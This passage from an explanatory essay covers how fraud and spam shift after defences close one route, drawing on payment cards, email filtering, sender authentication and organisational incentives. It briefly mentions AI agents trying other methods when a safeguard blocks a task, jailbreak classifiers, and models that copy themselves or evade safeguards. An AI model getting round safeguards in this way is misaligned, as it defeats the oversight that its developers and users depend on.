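The two Federal Reserve banks reached different results for the United States. In King's figures, which combine credit and debit cards, the in-person fraud rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2016, while the remote rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7. Remote losses reached nearly $4.6 billion in 2016, roughly $0.8 billion more than they would have been at the 2015 rate. This looks like fraud moving from in-person to remote payments, though it is only one year of data.

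The Kansas City Fed tracked debit card fraud for a decade and found no immediate surge in online fraud after the liability shift. On the signature networks, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the shift could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 cents from 2015 to 2017 and by slightly more than 2 cents from 2017 to 2019. On the PIN networks, online fraud quadrupled from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 before the shift, then rose by less than 3 cents and later fell.

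The bank offers two explanations. One is that criminals had little reason to leave, because the stripe still worked. If so, the American figures are weak evidence of what happens when a route closes. The other is that American banks and shops had already built defences against online fraud. Online shopping was a large business by 2015, whereas countries that adopted chips in the early 2000s had much less of it to protect. On this explanation, displacement would depend on how well the next route is defended. The international figures give this some support, because the American online fraud rate was lower than the Australian and French rates until very recently.

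Growth in online debit payments explains most of the increase in money lost. The value of these payments on the signature networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so losses would have grown fivefold even at a constant fraud rate. The fraud rate also rose by a little under half between 2011 and 2019, judging by the losses that banks, shops and customers bore.

The rise may have continued. A survey by Pulse, a debit network, put the average online rate at 26.1 cents in 2019 and 41.6 cents in 2023, but it weighted small and large banks equally, so its figures are not comparable with the Kansas City Fed's.

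Displacement probably raised online fraud rates when many countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s. The evidence for displacement in the United States is weaker. In both Britain and the United States, growth in spending accounts for most of the later rise in losses.

### Checking the customer online

Online payments eventually got their own safeguard, a system called 3-D Secure. The shop's website sends the payment details to the bank that issued the card. The bank may approve the payment based on what it already knows, or ask the customer to enter a one-time passcode or confirm the purchase in a banking app. It then returns a proof that the shop attaches to the payment.

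In the United States, a shop that uses the system successfully also passes the liability for fraud to the bank. Even so, American shops adopted it less widely than those in Europe and Australia.

European law requires strong customer authentication for many payments. The customer must supply two kinds of proof from among something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication code this generates must also be specific to the amount and the payee. A criminal who intercepts the code therefore cannot use it to pay someone else, which gives online purchases roughly the protection that the chip gives in a shop.

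Such measures can reduce fraud on remote payments, which the chip did not protect, as they did in France. By 2017, 73% of French merchants supported 3-D Secure, and the remote fraud rate had fallen to 26.0 cents per €100. The rate for internet payments alone was 12.4 cents in 2025, half its 2020 level.

Across the European Economic Area, the fraud rate is still much higher for remote card payments than for in-person ones. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put card fraud in 2024 at 9.1 cents per €100 for remote payments and 0.7 cents for in-person payments. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud.

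Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. The rate was about 17 times higher when the payee was outside the EEA than when it was in the customer's own country. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication, because the law exempts some kinds of payment and purchases abroad differ from purchases at home in other ways.

The French figures show how much the choice of exemptions matters. For domestic internet payments in 2025, the rates were:

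- 6 cents per €100 for payments that used 3-D Secure with strong authentication
- 3 cents for those that used 3-D Secure but were exempt from the extra step
- 13 cents for those that used neither

Banks were evidently good at identifying safe payments when they had information from 3-D Secure. Payments that bypassed the system were riskier, and many of these were subscriptions and other charges that the merchant started without the customer present.

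The fraud rate on French card orders by post and telephone rose from 27.1 to 32.2 cents per €100 between 2024 and 2025, although the amount stolen this way fell by 7%. The rate rose because France was restricting these payments and total spending through them fell by 21%, so the increase doesn't show that fraud moved there from the internet.

In Britain, online security seems to have reduced the average theft more than the total stolen. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the banking trade body UK Finance puts remote card fraud at £423.5 million in 2025, close to the £432.3 million of 2016. The number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and other authentication with reducing the loss per case. Total card fraud was 5.7p per £100 spent, lower than the 7.0p that King gives for 2017.

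### Stolen cards in phone wallets

A payment token replaces the card number and works only in a particular setting, such as one phone or one online shop. Tokens stolen from a shop are useless anywhere else. A phone wallet combines a token with one-time codes like those from a chip, so a criminal who copies the data from one payment cannot reuse it for another.

The weak point is enrolment, when the customer adds a card to the phone. A criminal with stolen card details can try to add the card to their own phone. If the bank texts a passcode to the real customer, the criminal can call the customer, pretend to be from the bank and ask for it. The criminal's phone can then make payments with a valid token and valid codes.

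UK Finance reports that criminals commonly trick customers out of passcodes for this purpose, or to make single online purchases. The consumer group Which? argues that warning customers not to share passcodes will not be enough.

OSMP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the fraud rate for phone payments in French shops fell by 74% between 2022 and 2024, and links this to the systematic use of strong authentication when customers enrolled their cards. Regulators had reminded banks that the rules required this authentication. The rate fell again in 2025, from 1.6 to 0.9 cents per €100, the same as the rate for contactless payments as a whole.

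The fall came while phone payments grew from about 6% of in-person card payments in 2022 to 19% in 2025, so abuse of a new route did not have to keep rising as more people used it. Enrolment was a good place for the fix because a criminal had to enrol a stolen card on a phone before using it that way in any shop.

### Customers tricked into authorising payments

Authentication can establish that the real customer approved a payment, but the customer may have approved it because of a lie. For example, a caller posing as the bank's fraud department may persuade someone to confirm a transfer to "protect" their savings. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still worked against the frauds it was meant to stop, but that criminals were increasingly manipulating customers or targeting payments exempt from it.

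In France, fraud by manipulation reached €516 million in 2025, up 34% in a year. It accounted for about 42% of all payment fraud, compared with 22% in 2021. OSMP estimates the figure by adding fraudulent card payments that passed strong authentication to fraudulent transfers from online banking. Some of these will have involved stolen access rather than a deceived customer. All the growth in 2025 came from transfers, which rose from €244 million to €376 million, while the card part stayed at €140 million.

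Manipulation also accounted for most of the money stolen through bank transfers in the EEA, and its share rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud.

In Britain in 2025, losses from payments made by criminals fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from payments that victims were persuaded to make rose by 19% to £576.4 million. This is consistent with displacement, but the totals do not show whether the same criminals changed methods.

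The kinds of deception changed as well. In 2020, more than half of the losses from authorised payments came from redirection, in which the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier but sends the money to a criminal's account. By 2025, redirection's share was under a quarter. Losses to dishonest payees, such as fake investment funds and sellers who never deliver, rose by 35% in a year to £437 million. That total includes some frauds that began in earlier years, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they were defrauded.

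British banks can warn a customer when the name they enter does not match the account they are paying. This can catch a redirected payment, but it does not help a customer who knows whom they are paying and believes a fraudulent investment is real.

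## Email spam, filters and proof of the sender

Early email had the same weakness as caller ID, because the sender's side supplied the identity and nobody checked it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) sets out how one mail server passes a message to another. The sending server gives a return address, lists the recipients and then sends the text. The receiving server replies "OK" after each step. It can reject a recipient who has no mailbox there, but the protocol includes no check of the return address, so any server could send mail under anyone's address.

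Each message also names a sender in the "From" line that people see. This line is part of the text, like the letterhead on a letter inside an envelope, and it can differ from the return address.

Postel called passing mail through other servers an important feature. It let messages travel between networks that weren't directly connected, but spammers later used it to send mail through strangers' machines.

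### Open relays and blocklists

An open relay is a mail server that forwards messages from anyone to anyone. Spammers used open relays to hide where their mail came from, and the relay's owner paid for the traffic. According to Namefi's *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation*, a history by a domain registration company, open relays fell from over 90% of mail-sending servers to well under 1% over several years. The mail program Sendmail helped by turning off relaying by default in 1998. Closing relays blocked this whole method of sending spam, because a closed relay refuses to forward any stranger's mail, whatever it contains.

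Closing relays one at a time was slow, so receivers also needed a way to refuse mail from relays that were still open. One public blocklist dates from 1997, when, according to Namefi, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie released the addresses of spam senders they had been collecting for their own use. A receiving server could look up the sender's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, and refuse the mail before accepting any text. But a list of known offenders does not cover a machine that has never sent spam. Spammers also attacked the lists, and one operator, Osirusoft, closed its lists in August 2003 after attackers flooded it with traffic.

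Spammers also exploited other parts of the protocol. Servers reject recipients who do not exist, so spammers could try thousands of likely names and keep the ones a server accepted. And because error reports go to the return address, a spammer who forged someone's address could flood that person with reports.

### Filters that count words

Early filters looked for fixed signs of spam. Brunton's 2013 history *Spam* describes one that used 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and 20 other features. Its designers assumed that spam usually had no attachments, usually arrived at night and almost never came from university addresses. Within about a decade, nearly all of these assumptions were wrong. Another filter, SpamAssassin, treated mail dated 2010 as suspicious under a rule written when 2010 was far in the future.

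In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that work out the signs of spam from each user's own mail. Suppose such a filter has processed 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and has counted how many of each contain certain words (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| madam | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| guarantee | 180 | 20 | 9 |
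| republic | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| though | 20 | 180 | 1/9 |
| tonight | 10 | 90 | 1/9 |
| apparently | 10 | 40 | 1/4 |

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the filter can multiply the ratios of the words in a new message to get the odds, $O$, that it is spam. The probability is then $O/(1+O)$. This method assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is false, but it works well in practice.

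A message containing "madam", "guarantee" and "republic" has odds of 9 × 9 × 4 = 324, or a 99.7% probability of being spam. The spammer can lower this without changing the sales pitch:

- Adding "though" cuts the odds to 36 and the probability to 97.3%.
- Adding "tonight" as well cuts the odds to 4 and the probability to 80%.
- Adding "apparently" too cuts the odds to 1 and the probability to 50%.

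If the filter blocks every message with a spam probability above 90%, adding two harmless words is enough to get a spam message through. This works less well once the filter has processed the padded messages. When "though" appears in 180 of every 1,000 spam messages, it is as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so adding it no longer helps the spammer. According to Namefi, filters had adapted by 2004 and 2005 through frequent retraining and by giving common words less weight.

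Filter designers could not just block more mail, because losing a real message does much more harm than having to delete a piece of spam, which takes about four seconds. One early statistical filter wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, compared with 0.03% for Graham's filter. Designers therefore let doubtful messages through, so spammers only had to make a filter unsure about their mail.

Graham did not expect filters to catch all spam, but he argued that if they cut the response rate far enough, spam would become unprofitable and the senders would give up. Brunton concludes that Graham both won and lost. His filters effectively destroyed email spam as it then existed, including the semi-respectable marketing whose legal notices and unsubscribe instructions made it easy to recognise, but the spammers who remained changed their methods.

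### Pictures, documents and hijacked computers

One way spammers evaded word filters was to put the sales pitch in a picture. At the end of 2006, over half of all spam used images, often with visual noise to confuse text-recognition software. Filter makers improved their text recognition and added ways to spot near-identical pictures. Image spam fell from 52% of all spam in January 2007 to 8% in July. Spammers then moved to PDF files, which made up 30% of spam on 7 August but less than 1% on 29 August, after filters began to process the documents. These figures are shares of all spam, so they show that spammers abandoned a format but not whether they sent less spam overall.

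The episodes partly fit the claim about new access routes. The old filters missed abuse in pictures and documents, and fixes for each format closed the gap within months or weeks. But email could carry pictures before Graham's essay, so pictures were an old route that the filters had never covered.

Spammers also began sending from botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. Many of these were home computers with no record of sending spam, so blocklists did not include them. Namefi gives an estimate that the Cutwail botnet had 1.5 to 2 million computers at its peak in 2009 and could send 74 billion messages a day. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) attributes the move to botnets largely to earlier defences, including blocklists and the closure of machines that relayed strangers'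 mail. This is displacement, although the paper's evidence for it is that the move came after the defences.

Botnets undermined Graham's economic argument by making spam so cheap to send. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet to measure how often spam led to a sale. According to Namefi's account of the study, nearly 350 million messages over 26 days produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million.

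Internet providers responded by blocking home computers from delivering mail directly to other people's mail servers. In 2007, the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus published a list of home internet address ranges so that receivers could refuse mail sent directly from them. This list was broader than a list of known offenders because it covered computers that criminals had not yet infected. Some spammers then rented many addresses legitimately and sent a little mail from each. Others broke into customer accounts at trusted mailing companies, as happened at SendGrid in 2020.

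### Disconnecting McColo

Botnet controllers needed servers to send instructions, so those servers looked like a choke point, a step that abusers must pass through whichever route they use. Six major botnets had control servers at McColo, a California hosting company that Spamhaus had been warning about for several years.

On 11 November 2008 McColo's two internet providers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. The computers stayed infected but no longer received orders to send spam. According to reports at the time, spam fell worldwide by between half and three-quarters.

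Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop in spam using seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. He also found that the botnets had been sending much of the spam that was easiest to catch. The provider had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day because the recipient did not exist, but after the shutdown it rejected about 50,000 a day. Spam caught by blocklists fell by more than spam overall, so customers who relied only on blocklists benefited less than the headline figures suggest.

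The McColo shutdown reduced spam for a few months, until the company's customers could set up elsewhere. By 7 February 2009, *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) was reporting that the lull had ended. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of spam-sending regions had seen some reduction, but that total volume had returned to its earlier level. Spamhaus had expected the gangs to infect many more computers with software that did not depend on McColo.

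A later operation against the Necurs botnet targeted future control servers as well as existing ones. Necurs used an algorithm to generate new internet addresses for its control servers. In 2020 Microsoft worked out the algorithm, predicted more than six million addresses it would produce over the next 25 months, and stopped the botnet from using them.

### The banks behind the advertisements

*Click Trajectories* looked for a step that spammers would find harder to replace. Its researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and tried to buy goods from them. They traced one advertisement for Viagra from a botnet to a web address registered in Russia, a site hosted in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

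The researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which banks authorised 76. Only 13 banks handled those payments for the sellers, and three of them served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers compared how easily a seller could replace each part of the business:

| Resource | Supply | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked computers | Millions | $5–10 per thousand in Asia, about $200 per thousand in the West |
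| Web hosting | Thousands of providers | From about $30 a month |
| Web address | Roughly 900 accredited sellers | Often under $1 in bulk |
| Account for card payments | Few willing banks | At least five days, with some of the seller's money held back |

The 95% figure covers medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software, but not pornography or gambling. It also assumes that each sales organisation used the same banks across all its websites, an assumption the test purchases largely supported.

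Over four months, Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from sellers who advertised through spam. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse payments to the banks involved, but did not cut anyone off themselves.

Companies whose products the sellers were copying tested the idea by complaining through the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations for about two years, completed 429 purchases and obtained records of roughly 170 of these complaints. In nearly every case, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

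Losing an account did not always stop the seller. *Priceless* counted what happened after 233 accounts went out of use, 48 of them following complaints:

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Different bank | 66 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| No further success | 26 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

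Complaints mostly made pharmacies switch banks. They seem to have done more damage to software sellers, although 16 accounts is a small sample. Persistence probably explains the difference. From November 2011 one software company, identified as Microsoft in slides by Savage (2013), pursued every new account the sellers opened. Several sellers closed, and one trader wrote on a Russian forum that the sun was setting on the business. Two others kept their banks by removing the company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it.

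Pharmacies found ways to hide their sales. In 2010 they gave card networks the correct category for close to 90% of transactions, but by the last two months of the study they were miscoding about 70%, for instance as cosmetics or groceries. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

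The records end in July 2012, about eight months into the software trade's collapse, so they cannot show whether it was permanent. Google (2015) still listed disrupted payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes. Pressure on banks can only work against spam that sells something by card, so it does nothing about phishing, in which a criminal impersonates someone the victim trusts, often to steal a password.

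### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

Phishing directly exploits email's lack of a sender check. The mail industry added that check in three stages, each of which uses the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign).

SPF, which dates from the early 2000s, lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM, which grew out of a 2004 Yahoo system, lets the sending domain add a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. DMARC, launched in 2012, connects these results to the "From" line and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

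| Standard | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain in the return address allows this server to send its mail | The "From" line may name someone else |
| DKIM | A domain signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts | The "From" line may name a different domain |
| DMARC | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain's owner may be a criminal |

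Suppose a criminal owns scam.example and puts bank.example in the "From" line. The message can pass SPF and DKIM for scam.example, but it fails DMARC because neither result matches bank.example. If the criminal registers bank-help.example and uses it throughout, the message passes all three checks.

None of the standards can show whether the recipient wants a message, since spammers can authenticate their mail too. The standards help filters indirectly. Once senders cannot impersonate another domain, each domain builds up its own record of complaints, which a filter can take into account.

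Adoption was slow. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) cites measurements from 2015 in which 40% of the million most popular domains used SPF and only 1% had a DMARC policy. Most of those policies did not require receivers to reject messages that failed, so receivers had to guess whether a failure meant forgery or a mistake. Scans listed in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 37% to 54% of popular domains at various dates. Email administrators interviewed for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) knew the technical weaknesses of all three standards, so ignorance does not seem to explain the delay, at least among specialists.

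### Mailing lists and another repair

In April 2014, after a wave of forged mail that used people's address books, Yahoo and then AOL told receivers to reject any message that showed their domain as the sender but failed DMARC. This broke ordinary mailing lists, because a list sends each subscriber's message to everyone else from its own server, often after adding a footer or a label in the subject line.

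That server is not on Yahoo's SPF list, and the added text invalidates Yahoo's DKIM signature. A Yahoo user's legitimate message to a mailing list therefore failed DMARC, and Gmail, Hotmail and other providers rejected it. The rule could not distinguish a mailing list from a forger because both sent mail in Yahoo's name from a server Yahoo had not approved.

ARC followed in 2019. It lets a mailing list or other forwarder record whether a message passed the checks when it arrived, and sign that record. The final receiver can then accept the message even if it fails the checks after forwarding, but it has to decide whether to trust the forwarder, since a dishonest one could sign a false record.

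ARC's early results were mixed. Carpenter (2019), in *DMARC [was "Father of e-Marketing"]*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, reported that messages from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, were going to spam because of DMARC failures. Carpenter had also seen a forwarded message marked as spam as a result of ARC.

Jack Haverty, another early internet engineer, called DMARC and similar techniques "workarounds". In the same discussion, Haverty (2019) recalled arguing in about 1975 that email should record how much each person sent, so that operators could charge heavy users. He lost to colleagues who thought everything should be free.

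At Storm's rate of one sale per 12.5 million messages, a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would have cost the spammer $1,250 per sale. Botnets would have weakened this deterrent, though, because the owners of the hijacked computers might have received the bills.

### Rules for bulk senders since 2024

Large mail providers eventually made authentication a condition of delivery. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) announced rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo backed the same changes. From February 2024, these senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click and keep spam complaints below a limit.

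Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so a domain can comply without asking receivers to block messages that fail the check. This avoids repeating the mailing-list problem, but the policy does not ask receivers to reject forgeries of the domain's name either. The complaint limit deals more directly with unwanted mail. Senders whose reported spam rate exceeds 0.3% lose access to Google's help with delivery problems.

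The measured effect on authentication was large. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion use the same baseline, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. A 2022 Gmail rule had already cut such messages by 75%.

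These figures measure missing authentication, not spam, so part of the fall may come from honest companies correcting their settings. There is some evidence that abuse also fell. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google credited new Gmail security features and did not separate out any effect of the sender rules.

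### Spam contained

Email providers have contained spam without ending it. In 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, which Google estimated was more than 99.9% of the total. At that rate, no more than about 15 million a day got through, or roughly one every five or six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. The real number may be higher, because Google cannot count abuse that neither its filters nor its users notice.

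Spammers clearly still find it worthwhile to send billions of messages for the few that arrive. Some also try to fake a good reputation with "warm-up" services, which run pools of mailboxes that automatically open and answer one another's messages to make a new sender look popular. In early 2023 Google threatened to cut off one company, GMass, from Gmail, and made it close a pool of more than 80,000 accounts.

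Google announced in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* that, from November 2025, Gmail would increasingly delay or reject bulk mail that broke its rules. This puts more pressure on careless senders, but a phisher who properly authenticates a look-alike domain can still meet the technical requirements.

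## Why organisations repair where abuse last appeared

Companies may know of a better design long before they adopt it, as Bell did with separate signalling for telephone calls. Money explains much of that delay, and also helps explain why organisations so often wait for abuse and then repair the place where it happened.

### Losses that have already happened

A security manager who asks for a bigger budget before a breach has only an estimate of a loss that may never come, but afterwards can point to the damage. In *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, Shaikh and Siponen (2023) used British government surveys in which 722 firms described their most disruptive breach of the past year, with costs sorted into 12 bands from under £100 to £5 million or more. The odds that a firm had raised its security spending were about 27% higher for each step up in cost.

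The odds grew by about 69% per step when an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, had discovered the breach, and by 12% when the firm had found it. This difference is uncertain, because it passes the usual significance test only if one assumes its direction in advance.

Only about 4% of the firms reported spending more after their worst breach. Most had little reason to, because the typical breach cost no more than a few thousand pounds. Shaikh and Siponen cite earlier research in which organisations usually fixed the immediate technical problem and gave little thought to longer-term improvements. These findings suggest that organisations tend to make only immediate fixes when their losses are small.

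Losses at other companies can also lead a firm to spend more on security. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 security executives, 81% of whom had the support of senior management. Most of them credited breaches in the news, especially one at the health insurer Anthem. The five executives who lacked adequate support worked at firms that had had no recent trouble. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of company boards, found that directors without security expertise often ask "Could that happen to us?" after the media report an incident.

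However, the executives ranked industry best practice and formal frameworks above past attacks on their own firm as ways of setting priorities. Firms seem to have released money because of breaches, but relied more on general guidance to decide how to spend it. The sample was small, and IBM, which sponsored the study, found most of the participants.

Governments also spend far more on responding to damage than on preventing it. WashU (2021), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that 97% of US federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to relief and 3% to preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness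 just as much as relief* disputes this account. If it is right, politicians may be neglecting preparedness because they misjudge what voters want.

Organisations can also decide to spend more because of a predicted threat. In a survey published by IBM (2026), 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning about the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models. Only 64% had planned to do so after a breach. The two figures come from different rounds of questions and measure planned rather than actual spending, and IBM sells security services. The threat was also unusually vivid, because 78% of the organisations in the second round had heard reports about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Managers may find it easier to budget for an ability that someone has demonstrated than for one that experts only expect.

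### The price of replacement

A patch is usually cheaper than a new system in the short term. In an invented example, a patch costs $1 million and lasts a year, while a new system costs $8 million and ends the problem. Patching every year would cost more in total from the ninth year on. But a manager with a budget of $2 million a year cannot buy the new system, and patching is the better choice if the old equipment is due for replacement in three years anyway. AT&T was in a similar position when its measured fraud losses were too small to justify rebuilding its network.

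Software companies have another reason to delay security work. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that the first product to attract many users often takes most of the market, so it is rational for a company to release early and fix problems in later versions. Security controls also make work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract users. By the time abuse appears, customers and developers have built on the original design, and changing it can break things they rely on. Yahoo's 2014 email rule, for example, broke mailing lists.

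Performance matters as well. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, point to growing evidence that protections that slow a system by 10% or more are rarely widely used.

### Who bears the loss

An organisation has less reason to fix a flaw when somebody else pays for the damage. Anderson's main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. (Card networks later used liability in the same way, to make shops install chip terminals.)

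Sometimes the person who could prevent an attack barely notices it. For example, criminals can flood a website with traffic from a botnet of hijacked computers. Anderson suggested that a computer's owner might spend $100 to protect the machine from attack but would be unlikely to spend $1 to stop criminals using it against Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the networks that carried the traffic, since they could pressure their own customers.

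Buyers can reward safer products only if they can recognise them. Anderson borrowed the example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that pays for a safer design has the same problem if its customers cannot tell that it is safer.

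Independent testing can help, but the testers' incentives matter too. Anderson criticised a European certification scheme in which the seller chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to pick a lenient one.

These problems also apply to AI, since a person defrauded with a chatbot's help may have no dealings with its developer. Responsibility for access routes is also often divided. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services (27% each). The model's developer may not control those parts, and the firm that runs them usually cannot change how the model handles hostile input.

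### Why old safeguards stay

Organisations add safeguards after attacks but rarely remove them. *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* (Katz and Livshits, 2016), a report for Microsoft, attributes this to the difficulty of proving that a safeguard has outlived its purpose. If an attack disappears, criminals may have lost interest in it, or the safeguard may be keeping them away, in which case removing it would bring the attack back. A count of attacks looks the same in both cases. A developer who adds a classifier against one kind of jailbreak will have the same difficulty deciding when to switch it off.

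*The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) generalises the argument. One successful attack can show that a system needs more protection, but no observation can show that a protection is unnecessary, because it might stop a future attack. New evidence can therefore justify adding safeguards but not removing them. Schneier (2016), in a post of the same name, called this "both true and not true", but agreed that it mostly holds. In cryptography, for instance, experts' failure to break a code doesn't show that a cleverer attacker would also fail.

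Katz and Livshits looked for this build-up in Snort, a program that checks network traffic against a list of known signs of attack. Between the end of 2007 and September 2016, its maintainers added many more rules than they removed. In tests on Snort, as well as on a virus scanner and an advertisement blocker, scanning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

Individual rules also grew more complicated. One Snort rule already had 11 exceptions when users complained that it raised false alarms on ordinary email. The maintainers added a twelfth in the rule's 19th revision.

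A long list doesn't guarantee good protection. SaneSecurity, which supplies rules for the virus scanner ClamAV, claimed in 2016 that its roughly 4,000 rules caught 97% of malicious software, compared with 14% for ClamAV's own list of almost 250,000.

Katz and Livshits proposed applying old rules to only a sample of traffic and returning to full checks if an attack reappeared. In a simulation covering about nine years of Snort rules, this cut false alarms by about 20%, or 9.2 million, but let through a moderate number of attacks. They advised against removing a safeguard completely.

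The difficulty of retiring safeguards also weakens an otherwise good argument for reacting to attacks. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) uses a mathematical model to compare a defender who reacts with one who plans ahead. In some situations, a defender who gradually moves money from routes that nobody attacks to routes under attack does as well as the best fixed plan. This defender doesn't need to know in advance what attackers want, and spends nothing on attacks that never come. Chasing the latest bug probably works less well. The successful strategy requires taking money away from routes that nobody attacks, which is hard for an organisation that cannot justify removing any safeguard.

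### Why flying became safer

Aviation has a strong record of learning from disasters. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes. In 1987, for example, Congress ordered collision-avoidance systems for large airliners, a year after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California.

Worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* from MIT News. That makes each boarding about 39 times safer. Arnold Barnett, who led the research, credits technology, training and the work of safety agencies, so repairs made after accidents explain only part of the improvement.

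Such repairs work well in aviation because fixing one mechanical fault does not make others more common. If three faults cause 30, 25 and 20 deaths a year, repairing the worst one cuts the total from 75 to 45, a fall of 40%.

Suppose that an attacker can use any of three routes, with success rates of 30%, 25% and 20%. If the best route is closed, the attacker can switch to the one that works 25% of the time, so the success rate falls by only a sixth. The harm from accidents is the sum $\sum_i d_i$ of the deaths from each fault, while the success rate of a well-informed attacker is the maximum $\max_i s_i$ over the routes. Real attackers fall between these two cases, because they don't always know the best route and switching takes effort.

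AI failures can resemble either case. A model that misreads a medical form is like a faulty part. An agent that tries other methods when a safeguard blocks its task is more like an attacker, even if nobody told it to cause harm.

### How OpenAI decides what to prepare for

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies set out the dangers they plan for and what they will do about them. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it was safe to proceed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which drew partly on Meta's, the company closely tracks an AI ability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

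- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

Because the harms on OpenAI's list must be of a new kind, the company cannot simply copy the list from past incidents. It says that experience with earlier products helps with existing risks, but that new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. In 2025 it tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It judged at the time that its models could not yet cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so it was planning for these threats before its models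 made them possible.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, although it was already investigating people who used its products for influence operations. It judged that the harm did not fit its definition of severe, and chose to handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations instead. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revised framework's attention to emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were worried by the changes.

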